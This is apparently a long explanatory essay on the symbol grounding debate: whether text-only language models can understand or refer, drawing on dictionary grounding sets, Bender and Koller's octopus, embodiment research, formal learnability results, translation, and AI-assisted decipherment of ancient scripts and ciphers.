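| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The smallest sets contain about 1.3 to 1.5 percent of the words. The editors of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries, which are for people with limited English, tried to write every definition with about 2,000 common words, more than four times as many as necessary. Finding the smallest set takes so much computation that after several days the researchers had only nearly optimal sets for the two large dictionaries, so the true minimum for those may be slightly lower.

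A real reader would need more words than this. The analysis treats a definition as an unordered list of words, so "a dog that chases a cat" and "a cat that chases a dog" look identical. Definitions are also approximate. For example, a horse painted with stripes fits the definition of a zebra. Small errors could build up from one definition to the next, and a few words in Merriam-Webster are 14 steps from the Kernel. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also make an exception for new sensations, saying that someone has to see ochre to learn which color it is.

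The smallest sets also include words that are hard to teach by pointing. Between 51 and 84 percent of their words come from the *Core*, the part of the Kernel whose words can be defined using only other Core words. In the toy dictionary, the Core is "horse", "animal" and "ride". Core words in the real dictionaries are common and people learn them early, but on average they are less concrete than the rest of the Kernel. The researchers suggest that someone could teach even a word like "another" by pointing at people, but this is harder than teaching "horse" by pointing at a horse. A larger set with more concrete words might be easier to ground.

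Still, the result greatly reduces how much grounding a system would need under Harnad's argument. Contact with the things named by a thousand or so well-chosen words would in principle be enough for it to understand a library that mentions scalpels, lathes and lemurs, even if it had never encountered any of them. A model trained on captioned photographs might seem to meet that requirement already.

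In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad sets a stricter condition. Besides naming what it receives, a system must learn categories by trial and error and do the right thing with each kind of thing. His test is a robotic version of the Turing test, in which a machine must match people's ability to perceive, act and converse. By this standard, a text-only model has not grounded any words. Reading can't change this, because a learner can only learn from definitions after grounding some words directly. Harnad says that such models cheat by matching patterns in text written by people whose own words were grounded.

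In the same piece, Harnad concedes that the source of a definition doesn't have to be grounded, as long as the learner's words are. People learn words from a printed dictionary, which understands nothing, and he says they can learn from a language model in the same way. So an ungrounded system could pass recorded knowledge on to someone who understands it, even if the system doesn't.

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) also admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him and that nobody understands how it can do so much. He suggests that regularities in language that become visible only in huge amounts of text may partly make up for the missing grounding, a possibility the dictionary argument gave no reason to expect.

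### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the argument to cover language models. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how B will reply to A. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A while pretending to be B.

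Bender and Koller use *form* for the words themselves and *meaning* for the relation between those words and something outside language, chiefly what the speaker is trying to communicate. They conclude that a text-only model cannot learn meaning, because it receives only form, which is one side of that relation.

A text about coconuts may contain information about them even though it contains no coconuts. Similarly, a reader who had never seen the sea could learn from the numbers in a tide table that something rises and falls about twice a day. The argument therefore also needs the premise that no amount of such information is enough to recover the relation. Some replies deny this by appealing to shared structure. For example, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that the octopus could match the relations among words with the relations among images.

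The octopus also has more to work with than a text-only model does. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a set of teaching materials, asks students how the octopus might use the tides, or notice that the messages change between day and night. If it felt the tide turn whenever a certain word appeared, it could link that word to the tide and use it as an anchor for working out others. The materials also ask whether conversations about constants such as π could provide anchors without any shared experience. They point out that the octopus must prefer simple explanations, because otherwise it would have a practically infinite number of theories about what the islanders are discussing.

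Bender and Koller predicted that two events would expose the octopus. First, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks. Second, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to fight it off.

The catapult episode mainly tests inferring. The octopus has the instructions and could state what they contain, but to comment usefully it must work out what they imply, such as that the arm will snap or the coconut will fall short. If A asked for a better design, that would test applying. The bear episode tests applying under time pressure, because the octopus must use what it has learned about sticks and animals to solve a problem that nobody on the cable has discussed. Neither episode tests acting, since A builds the catapult and swings the stick.

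Bender and Koller tried similar questions on GPT-2, a text-only model from OpenAI. It gave no coherent advice about the bear and failed at simple arithmetic, which they argued was beyond any model trained only on text. *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), an essay on the debate, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen soon tried the same questions on GPT-3, its much larger text-only successor. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear.

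The arithmetic result is direct evidence against what Bender and Koller claimed. Sums are relations among numerals, so a text with enough correct sums contains the pattern needed to do new ones, and a model can find that pattern without counting objects. But this doesn't mean a model can learn everything about coconuts from text, because whether a coconut catapult works depends on the weight of the coconut and the strength of the wood.

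The bear result is weaker evidence because GPT-3 had trained on a large part of the web, which includes advice about bear attacks, while the octopus had only heard two people chatting. *To Dissect an Octopus* objects that roughly recalling a park service's advice is not the same as inventing a solution. GPT-3 may have been stating recorded knowledge, when the test was meant to require applying it. The answer is also hard to grade, since the usual advice differs for black bears and grizzlies and A doesn't say which is chasing her.

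GPT-2's failure was not strong evidence either. As the essay explains, GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, and a page that opens with a bear attack is as likely to be a story as a set of safety instructions. A model can have information but not use it when someone asks in the wrong way. The leading models of 2026 handle questions like these well, but they are not text-only.

*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that Bender and Koller's octopus hears too little. It proposes an octopus that has also tapped a transatlantic internet cable and learned from the world's web traffic for 20 years, and argues that a language model could in principle come to understand language much as a person does. Much of the original story's appeal comes from having two people exchange small talk. However, Bender and Koller meant their conclusion to hold for any amount of text, so the internet cable example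 refutes it only if the extra text provides the missing relation.

More basically, it isn't clear what result would settle the dispute. *To Dissect an Octopus* says that the two episodes are illustrations, and that it predicts only that a text-trained system would fail some sufficiently sensitive test. No list of passed tests can refute that prediction, because the system might still fail the next one. Skeptics can also decide afterward that a test was too easy. Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) as a test of common sense, was asked what to conclude if a statistical system passed it. She answered that "the WSC is not the test we thought it was". Later results gave her answer some support, since systems scored above 90 percent on the WSC while failing other tests, but passed tests could never change the mind of someone who always answered this way.

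*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) adds that the octopus story sets no specific conditions on the two speakers. The octopus might fool an islander who likes to chat about the weather, but it might fail within minutes with an engineer.

The story therefore combines two separate questions, whether the octopus knows what its words mean and whether its replies are good enough to use. Suppose it replied so well that A followed its advice, escaped the bear and never suspected anything. Bender and Koller could still say that the octopus didn't know what its words meant, just as Searle said of the man in the room, but A would have got everything she needed. The part of their argument that matters for using recorded knowledge is the prediction that the replies will fail, and that prediction was wrong about arithmetic.

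### Does understanding re-run perception?

The argument from embodied cognition begins with how people understand words. Its best-known version is the theory of *perceptual symbols*, which the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou published in 1999. Ostarek and Bottini (2021) describe the theory in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*. When people experience something, they attend to parts of it, and the brain stores a record of those parts. For a lemon, these might include the yellow skin, the sour taste and the feel of squeezing it. The brain organizes related records into a *simulator*. When the person later reads "lemon", the simulator partly re-creates the original sensory and motor states. Understanding the word consists of this re-creation, which is called a *simulation*.

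Context determines what the simulation includes. "She squeezed the lemon over the fish" might bring back the grip and the smell, while "the lemon rolled off the table" might bring back the shape and the movement. Simulators can also combine old material in new ways, which lets people think about things they have never encountered, such as dragons.

If understanding means re-creating experience, a text-only model has no experience to re-create and so does not understand as people do. Concluding that it can't use what it reads requires the further assumption that nothing else could serve the same purpose as re-creating experience. Under other theories of the human mind, that assumption is false. In one of them, concepts are word-like symbols that exchange information with the senses but don't depend on them, so a concept without sensory links would be poorer but still usable.

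Brain scans generally support the idea that simulation happens. Ostarek and Bottini report broad agreement that words for actions and visible objects often activate the brain systems for acting and seeing. But simulation could accompany understanding without contributing to it, just as engine noise accompanies a car's motion without causing it. Ostarek and Bottini distinguish three possibilities: simulation is necessary for understanding words, it helps but isn't necessary, or it makes no difference.

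For years, researchers cited the *action-sentence compatibility effect*, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002, as evidence that simulation matters. Participants judged whether sentences made sense, answering with a hand movement toward or away from the body. Some sentences described movement toward the reader, such as "Courtney handed you the notebook", and others described movement away, such as "You handed Courtney the notebook". People answered faster when their hand moved in the direction the sentence described. The explanation was that understanding the sentence had already started the matching movement. *Spatial and Motor Aspects in the “Action-Sentence Compatibility Effect”* (2021) notes that the effect appeared with both concrete and abstract sentences.

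Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, tested one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories with more than 1,000 participants. They fixed the methods and analysis in advance, and both Glenberg and Kaschak took part. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero.

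*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (2023), a consensus paper by researchers in the field, offers a partial defense. In almost every laboratory whose data it shows, the results formed two clusters, one with faster matching movements and one with slower ones, which canceled out on average. Participants also heard the sentences instead of reading them, had to decide each time whether to respond, and got a new signal each time telling them which way to move. These complications might explain a missing effect. But the original theory predicted that matching movements would be faster, and people who were slower don't support it unless the theory can predict who they will be.

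Even a reliable effect would be weak evidence that readers simulate whole sentences. *Sentence-based mental simulations* (2022) points out that the sentences tend to end with the words that give the direction of the action, such as "to you" or "to Andy". Participants may have reacted to those words just before moving, without simulating the whole sentence. *The action-sentence compatibility effect in third person action sentence comprehension* (2025) describes the effect as unstable, particularly for sentences about someone other than the reader.

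Other experiments have a similar weakness. In one that Ostarek and Bottini discuss, people who read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky then recognize a picture of an eagle faster if its wings are spread. Readers may have formed a mental picture of the eagle, or they may have worked out that a flying eagle has its wings open, and either would explain the result.

### Evidence from people with motor impairments

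A stronger test is to find people who can't simulate an action and see whether they still understand it. Millhouse and colleagues describe two cases. Patients given drugs that block signals from nerves to muscles can't move, but they remain conscious and think almost normally. People with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralyzed, have written whole books by blinking. So people can think while they are paralyzed, but these people had moved normally before and may have needed that experience to form their concepts.

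Ostarek and Bottini report that people born without hands understand and remember other people's hand actions as well as anyone else does, and that their eyes move ahead to where a hand is going. But they typically take about a second longer than other people to say whether a picture shows a left or a right hand, and one study found that they had poorer short-term memory for hand actions. This pattern fits the view that motor simulation helps with some tasks, but rules out the view that understanding hand actions requires it.

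Experiments on healthy people also suggest that the motor system helps people understand language. Millhouse and colleagues report that the psychologist Daniel Casasanto said magnetic stimulation that disrupts motor areas of the brain impairs understanding of related words. Diseases that damage the brain's control of movement may have similar effects. *Motor–Language Coupling in Huntington's Disease Families* (2014) used a version of the action-sentence task in which people respond with an open or closed hand. It cites earlier studies in which Parkinson's disease changed the results but damage outside the brain did not. Eighteen laboratories couldn't reproduce another form of the effect that those studies depend on. The studies also measured reaction times, so they don't show that patients no longer understood the sentences.

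None of this shows what happens without any simulation. People born without hands have watched others use theirs, so they may simulate hand actions visually. Ostarek and Bottini cite a review of brain scans in which action concepts consistently activated areas for seeing motion but not areas for producing it. So people with hands may understand actions mostly through vision too. A text-only model has no experience of seeing or performing actions, but even proof that people need simulation would not show that machines do.

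To test the broader claim in people, Ostarek and Bottini recommend using concepts that only one sense can supply. Color is their main example, because someone born blind can't hear or feel red instead.

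## What can be worked out from text alone, in principle?

A person born blind can read about red in the same books as everyone else. How much any reader can learn from text alone depends on how much of the world is reflected in the patterns of words, which is partly a mathematical question.

### How the world gets into the words

In 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth wrote that you know a word by the company it keeps. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains the idea by noting that people often guess roughly what an unknown word means from the sentences around it. Someone who reads that a hunter wiped his blick, slid it into its sheath and hung the sheath on his belt will guess that a blick is a kind of knife. But that guess depends on knowing the other words. A text-only model starts training without knowing any, so it has to rely on *distributional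 learning*, which means learning about words from where they occur and what occurs near them.

A reader can work out some facts about the world from text alone because writers choose their words in response to it. Suppose a diarist records the weather for 100 days. It rains on 30 of them, and 10 of those 30 also have thunder. The word "thunder" then appears in 10 entries, and "rain" appears in those 10 and 20 others. By counting these entries, a reader who knew neither word could still work out that whatever "thunder" stands for doesn't happen without whatever "rain" stands for.

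The diarist's habits also affect the counts. Suppose she never mentions rain when she writes about thunder, because she thinks it is obvious. The two words then never appear together, and the reader will wrongly conclude that thunder happens only on dry days. To learn about the world from text, a learner has to allow for how people write.

*Language Models Model Language* (2025) claims that distributional learning lets a system infer meaning from relations within the text alone the vast majority of the time. It also argues that the demand for grounding is misplaced, because language is a self-contained universe of texts and not a map of the physical world. The diary is a counterexample to this second claim, because different weather would have produced different entries. In *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) take the more moderate view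 that the regularities of language give text-only models partial grounding.

### Six color words on a circle

Suppose a learner has worked out from text how similar six color words are to one another, but not which color any of them stands for. The similarities place the words at equal distances around a circle, in the order red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple. The learner must match the words to six color patches, whose similarities also place them at equal distances around a circle.

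There are 720 ways to do this, but most put similar words on dissimilar colors. To fit the similarities, the learner can put "red" on any of the six patches and then continue around the circle in either direction. That gives 6 × 2 = 12 matchings, all equally good. Here are three of them:

| Word | Correct matching | Shifted by one place | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | orange | red |
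| orange | orange | yellow | purple |
| yellow | yellow | green | blue |
| green | green | blue | green |
| blue | blue | purple | yellow |
| purple | purple | red | orange |

If someone now shows the learner which patch is red, "red" becomes an *anchor*, a word whose link to the world is fixed. Only the correct matching and its mirror image are left. Also showing the green patch would not help, because green is opposite red and stays in the same place in both matchings. Showing any of the other four colors would leave only the correct one. Two well-chosen anchors therefore fix all six words, much as a small grounding set can fix a whole dictionary.

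Real colors are not evenly spaced, and this can remove the ambiguity without any anchors. Suppose the gaps around the circle, in invented numbers of degrees, are 40 from red to orange, then 50 to yellow, 60 to green, 90 to blue, 70 to purple and 50 back to red. Only one gap is 40, so "red" and "orange" must go on the two patches with that gap between them. If the learner swaps those two words, the rest must run around the circle backwards, which puts the 60-degree gap between "yellow" and "green" on the 70-degree gap between purple and blue, so only the correct matching fits. One unusual gap would not be enough, because the learner could still swap the words on either side of it and reverse the rest.

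Real colors also differ in lightness. The most vivid yellow is far lighter than the most vivid blue, so a matching that swaps them fits badly. But irregularities help only if the learner's estimates are accurate enough to show them. With errors of 15 degrees, a learner couldn't tell a gap of 60 degrees from a gap of 70. Researchers have measured how accurately text-trained models capture the spacing of colors.

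Unlike the learner in this example, a text-only model has no patches to match with the words. But if developers later connected it to a camera, the irregularities could in principle let it work out which color was which without anyone labeling one.

### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. His point applies to the color words too. We can arrange a fork and five other utensils in a circle on paper and invent a relation that holds between neighbors. The six color words then fit the six utensils, with "red" standing for the fork. If the gaps between the colors are uneven, we can invent a relation that gives the utensils the same uneven gaps. This works for any six things. So if we know only that *some* relation among the things has the same pattern as the words, we know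 little more than how many things there are.

Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this objection in the debate about language models. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), which compares models' word vectors with people's brain responses to language, replies that the objection holds only against the bare claim that some relation exists. The color learner was matching one set of similarities with another, which rules out an invented relation among utensils. According to the paper, Newman himself proposed specifying the relation as a remedy.

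The remedy works for an observer who can specify which relation is meant. A text-only model may not be able to use it, because the model can specify "similarity" only with more words, and a skeptic can reinterpret those too. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that some relations are more natural than others, and that an interpretation using natural relations is better than one using contrived ones, whatever words people use to describe them. Another answer is that colors caused the pattern in the text, since writers used the word "red" because of tomatoes and blood, not because of forks. This answer is plausible, but it concedes Newman's point that structure isn't enough by itself.

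Some ambiguity is harmless. Quigley and Maynard point out that changing a system's internal concepts has no semantic effect if the overall mapping from its representations to meanings stays the same. For example, a robot could store each color under the code for a neighboring color and still fetch the red mug, as long as its camera and arm used the shifted codes consistently.

### What a learner can get from assertions

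In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied what a learner can get from *assertions*, by which they mean statements that two expressions have the same value. Programmers write assertions to test their code. For example, after a line that sets x to 3, a test may assert that x equals 3. Programmers want their tests to pass, so most of these assertions are true, and a reader can learn from them which expressions are equivalent. The English sentence "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" similarly equates two expressions.

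The researchers gave their imaginary learner more help than any real text could. It can query an *assertion oracle*, which always reports correctly whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. The learner must turn each expression into an internal representation. It succeeds if a second program, which cannot consult the oracle, can tell from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

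Their positive result is for *strongly transparent* languages, in which each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. If ⟦*e* | *κ*⟧ is the value of expression *e* in context *κ*, and ⟦*e*⟧ is its value standing alone, then ⟦*e* | *κ*⟧ = ⟦*e*⟧ for every *κ* where *e* is valid. Simple sums are like this, since 2+6 is 8 whatever comes before or after it.

The proof gives a way to learn any such language. The learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first. Given "2+6", it goes down the list, asking the oracle whether each string has the same value, and stops at the first one that does, which is "8". It then uses the position of "8" in the list as its representation of "2+6". The search for "4+4" also stops at "8", while the search for "7+6" stops at "13". Every search ends because the expression itself is somewhere in the list. Two expressions get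 the same position exactly when they have the same value, and transparency guarantees that this holds in every context.

This procedure would be impractically slow for long expressions, but the proof only has to show that learning is possible. The learner can sort expressions into groups with equal values, but it cannot learn from the procedure what those values are, so it is in the same position as the color learner before anyone provides the patches.

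The negative result concerns expressions whose value depends on context, such as variables and pronouns. The researchers constructed a family of programming languages, each with its own secret number *M*, which may be infinite. Each program in a language prints whether some finite number *n* is less than *M*. The learner must represent this comparison and the expression "True" so that the second program can determine, for every *n*, whether the two have the same value.

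Suppose the learner asks about many values of *n* up to 1,000, and the oracle always answers that the two expressions agree. *M* could then be either infinite or 1,001. When *n* is 2,000, the expressions agree if *M* is infinite and disagree if *M* is 1,001. The learner has received the same answers in both cases, so it forms the same representations and must be wrong about one of them. The same problem arises however large the numbers it asks about, so no algorithm can learn every language in the family by asking a finite number of questions.

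Merrill and colleagues conclude that ungrounded models seem to have a fundamental limit on what they can understand. But their standard is very demanding: it allows no errors and sets no limit on *n*. They note that if *n* has a maximum, the learner can find *M* by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities, so 20 questions are enough for numbers up to a million. A person who can see and touch things but doesn't know *M* would also fail the unlimited version. Grounding would help only if it somehow revealed *M*, so the theorem is as much about finite evidence as about the lack of grounding. Merrill and colleagues do not claim to have proved anything about natural languages, but they expect those to be harder than code, partly because words like "that" can depend on surroundings that the text doesn't record.

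### Learning which sentences follow from others

A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reached a more encouraging result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They proved that an ideal language model's probabilities reveal which sentences entail which, provided that speakers follow certain rules. One sentence *entails* another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. An *ideal* language model gives every text exactly the probability that people will produce it.

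In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose John is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three cats, and that speakers can say he has at least one, at least two or at least three. At each turn a speaker picks one of the true sentences or stops. If John has two cats, the speaker has three options each time, and if he has three cats, the speaker has four. The probability of "at least two" followed by "at least one" is ¼ × (1/3² + 1/4²), or about 4.3 percent, which is also the probability of saying "at least two" twice. The probability of "at least two" followed by "at least three" is only ¼ × 1/4², or about 1.6 percent, because both are true only if John has three cats. Someone who knew only these frequencies, and didn't know what a cat is, could work out that "at least two" entails "at least one" but not "at least three".

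People don't choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem assumes *Gricean* speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who try to be both informative and brief. For these speakers, sentence *x* entails sentence *y* exactly when

p(*xy*) / p(*x*$) = p(*yy*) / p(*y*$),

where p(*xy*) is the probability that a text begins with *x* and then *y*, and $ marks the end of a text. The equation holds when saying *y* after *x* is as pointless as saying *y* twice. In effect, the learner allows for the diarist's habit of leaving out the rain.

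The researchers calculated that estimating these probabilities by counting sentences would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly what GPT-3 trained on, if each sentence had four words. For ten-word sentences, it would take about 10^17, or 10 million times as many. A language model might do better because it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen. In an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible situations, a simple model that predicted each utterance from the previous two separated entailed pairs from others better than raw counts did.

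*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) then applied the test to real language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using ordinary English sentences. The models' probabilities predicted entailment well above chance, and on the general collections of sentences, better language models gave better predictions. Gricean speakers avoid saying what follows from what they have already said, so the theorem predicts that entailed sentences are unlikely to come next, but in the models they were mostly more likely.

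The reason may be that people repeat themselves and draw conclusions. One restaurant reviewer complained at length about the oysters' texture and taste, then added that the oysters were fairly disappointing. In books, news, reviews and other texts, the researchers found that between 0.24 and 1.88 percent of sentences followed from the five before them. They estimated that Gricean speakers would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that word patterns carry information about what follows from what, but is evidence against the theory of how they do so. The reversal wasn't universal, since the original test worked better for sentences with "and" and "or". According to a correction to the 2022 proof, the test can also mistake near-contradictions for entailments.

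### Meaning that depends on the situation

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) sets an upper limit on how well anyone can recover a speaker's meaning from the words alone. Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns that the situation makes obvious. For example, someone might ask a friend "have gum?" to mean "do you have gum?". If people meant "you" half the time and "her" the other half, nobody who saw only the words could guess right more than half the time.

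The proof generalizes this. Let *M* now be the meaning the speaker intends, *U* the words, and *C* the context, which covers everything else that the speaker and listener share. Then

H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*).

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, for someone who has only the words. On the right, H(*M* | *U*, *C*) is the uncertainty that remains in context, which is usually small, and I(*M*; *C* | *U*) is the uncertainty that the context removes. The larger the total, the lower the limit on how often the meaning can be guessed correctly from the words alone. More training data cannot raise this limit, because the missing information isn't in the words.

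The researchers tested this on 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of which had a dropped pronoun. The calculated limit on accuracy was about 93 percent. Reading the pronoun where it appeared and guessing "I" everywhere else was 85 percent accurate, and six language models did little better. In a second test, people had described one of three color chips to a partner, with phrases such as "darkish red", and the models had to estimate the exact color without seeing the chips. No model exceeded the calculated limit in either test.

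Cheng and Cotterell's theorem supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that text-only systems learn impoverished representations of what speakers mean. Their "context" includes the earlier conversation, which a model reading a whole transcript would have. Three of the six models had trained on images as well as text, but the same limit applied to them because they also received only the single line. So the limit depends on what information a reader has at the time, not on whether the reader's concepts are grounded. It should also matter less for manuals and textbooks, whose authors write for strangers who can't see their surroundings, than for face-to-face conversation.

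### Translation without parallel texts

Translation is a practical test of how much structure can reveal. Translation software usually learns from *parallel texts*, which give the same content in two languages, but programs can match words between some languages without them. For example, a program can learn vectors for English words from English text and for Spanish words from unrelated Spanish text. The vectors for each language form a cloud of points, with similarly used words close together. The program then rotates one cloud to line up with the other as closely as possible, and pairs each word with the nearest word from the other language.

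This works like the color circle, but with tens of thousands of words in hundreds of dimensions. The uneven spacing again makes matching possible, because "cat" and "gato" have similar neighbors at similar distances. The program relies on English and Spanish speakers writing about much the same world in much the same way, so it does worse when the languages are very different or the texts cover different subjects.

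The result is still a set of links between words. It lets someone who knows English read some Spanish, but someone who knows neither language learns only which words go together. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard argues that the method could go further. Xie and Alanwar report that he thinks reference itself is probably learnable from raw text, because patterns of co-occurrence are stable across media as well as languages. A program might then match a cloud of words with a cloud of images in the same way.

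*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) considers a harder case, in which the two languages need not share subjects or structure. The translator doesn't know what the animals are communicating about, but knows what sensible text looks like in the human language. A wrong translation will sooner or later produce nonsense, so the translator can reject it. This works better if the animals' communication is complex. If whales had only three calls, a translator could assign them almost any three meanings and nothing would sound wrong. The researchers proved how much data would be enough in two simplified models of language, and confirmed the results on artificial data. They conclude that translating animal communication may be feasible if it is complex enough, but we don't yet know whether it is.

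### Lost scripts

Linear A and Linear B are both scripts from Bronze Age Crete, but scholars can read only Linear B. According to AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), Alice Kober and Michael Ventris looked for patterns in where the signs of Linear B appeared and how word endings changed. In 1952 Ventris identified the language as Greek. He had no bilingual text, but he could compare the words with a known language and guess that some were the names of Cretan towns such as Knossos. He used those names to help work out the sounds of the signs.

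Linear A shares about 60 signs with Linear B, so scholars can guess the pronunciation of much of it. But Ancient Origins Unleashed's *The Lost Language AI Still Cannot Read* reports that the resulting words match no known language. In June 2026, Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed that the language was Semitic. According to Mint's *Cracking the code*, he guessed that one word in a prayer came from a root meaning "to dwell", used AI-written programs to test this against the other inscriptions, and arrived at a list of 408 words. That month, experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. In December, *3,800-Year-Old Phaistos Disk's Script May Have Been Designed to Conceal Sacred Texts* (Altuntaş, 2026) still described the language as lost.

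Many different guesses will seem to fit a small collection of text. Al-Ittihad's *هل يستطيع الذكاء الاصطناعي فك رموز اللغات القديمة؟*, an Arabic newspaper report, puts all surviving Linear A at no more than 7,500 signs, few enough that almost any theory will match some of them by chance. Structure can still reveal something about a language when no one can read the text. Altuntaş reports that Brent Davis of the University of Melbourne compared Linear A with the Phaistos Disk, another unread Cretan text, without knowing what either text meant. Davis assigned trial sounds to the disk's 45 signs and found that its language could closely resemble that of Linear A.

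Mint argues that no amount of computing can replace a missing anchor, and that even a model fluent enough to converse with a Minoan couldn't translate for us. Linear A is poor evidence for this because we have neither an anchor nor much text for it, so we can't tell from it what a learner could do with a trillion words of Minoan.

### Old ciphers

A cipher is an easier problem, because the solver usually knows the language underneath. Specialists solved the Copiale cipher in 2011 and the coded letters of Mary, Queen of Scots, in 2023 by combining purpose-built software with knowledge of old languages. In autumn 2026, people using general AI models solved dozens more, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said AI had helped crack most of them since mid-September.

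Carter Church, an engineer, gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and an image of an enciphered 1809 letter to Napoleon's general Marmont, and had a solution six hours later. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* describes about 1,300 marks using 155 different signs, with several signs for each common letter. The model had a lot of help from existing records. It could read French, and Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours* notes that the letter opened with a line of plain French. The model also searched the web and found a partial key giving the meanings of 33 signs, which covered about a third of the text. Nobody had connected this key with the letter before.

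For the rest, the model wrote a *simulated annealing* program. Such a program starts with a guess at the key, makes small random changes, and keeps those that make the output look more like French. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make the output worse, so it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre key.

A rough calculation shows why the solution is believable. If each sign stands for one of 26 letters, there are 26^155 possible keys, and identifying the right one takes about 729 bits of information (155 × 4.7). By Shannon's estimate for English, a letter of real text carries about 3.7 bits less than a random one. If French is similar, each letter that makes sense provides that much evidence against wrong keys, so about 200 letters should be enough to identify the right key. The coded letter has well over a thousand. Even so, The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after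 217 years in 6 hours* reports that five signs remain ambiguous because each appears only once. Historians could also check the solution against Napoleon's surviving instructions for what the letter should contain.

The same calculation wouldn't work for Linear A, however much of it archaeologists dug up, unless someone could tell sensible Minoan from nonsense. The Napoleonic key only turns signs into French, so a reader who knew no French could apply it perfectly and still not know that the letter was about troops.

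## Can a system's words refer to things it has never perceived?

Someone who first heard of General Marmont through the coded letter can ask where he was born, and the question is about Marmont even though the person asking knows almost nothing about him. People can also refer to someone while being badly wrong about them. The philosopher Saul Kripke remarked that he often heard Einstein credited with inventing the atomic bomb. People who say this could not be wrong about Einstein if their word "Einstein" didn't refer to him.

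An accurate description doesn't guarantee reference either. If a novelist invents a general who happens to match, in every detail, a real officer the novelist has never heard of, the novel still isn't about that officer. Whether a model's word "knife" refers to knives is therefore a separate question from how much the model knows about knives, and the answer depends on what makes any word refer to something.

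### Meaning from relations among concepts

According to *conceptual role semantics*, a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, especially the inferences it takes part in. The theory works best for words like "and". Someone knows what "and" means if they would infer "it is cold and it is wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and would infer each of those from the combined statement. The role of "knife" is much larger and includes links to blades, cutting, kitchens and injuries.

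Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used this theory in *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) to argue that language models probably capture important parts of meaning. If meaning comes from how internal states relate to one another, a model can have some of it without any contact with the things its words name. Examples from human language also support the theory. "Unicorn" means something although there are no unicorns, and "the morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning although both refer to Venus.

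In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) accept that models contain systematic relations among representations. They argue that these relations do not amount to human meaning, because the roles of human concepts depend on perception, action and the practice of giving reasons. But Piantadosi and Hill asked whether the relations can carry meaning without that support, so Floridi, Jia and Tohmé partly assume the answer.

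A more serious problem is that conceptual roles don't explain reference. As Newman's objection showed, one pattern of relations can fit many different sets of things. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that roles may be enough for words like "and", which don't stand for things in the world, but they look for something else to explain how "knife" refers to knives.

### Borrowing reference from other people

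In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His concepts of the two trees were practically the same, yet his words "elm" and "beech" each referred to the right tree. He explained this by a division of labor in which some people in the community can tell the trees apart and everyone else relies on them. The relations among concepts in one speaker's head therefore don't determine what a word refers to.

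A well-read model would have different concepts of the two trees, since many books mention that beeches have smooth bark. Putnam's more extreme example is a distant planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical. Before anyone discovered chemistry, people on both planets could have written exactly the same things about "water". Two models, each trained on one planet's writing, could then have identical weights. If their words refer at all, "water" refers to a different liquid in each, and no test of the models would reveal the difference.

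Kripke's *causal-historical* account explains how people borrow reference. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who uses the name centuries later refers to the person at the start of this chain, even if most of what they believe about that person is false. Words for kinds of things, such as "elm", can work similarly, except that the chain starts with samples of the kind.

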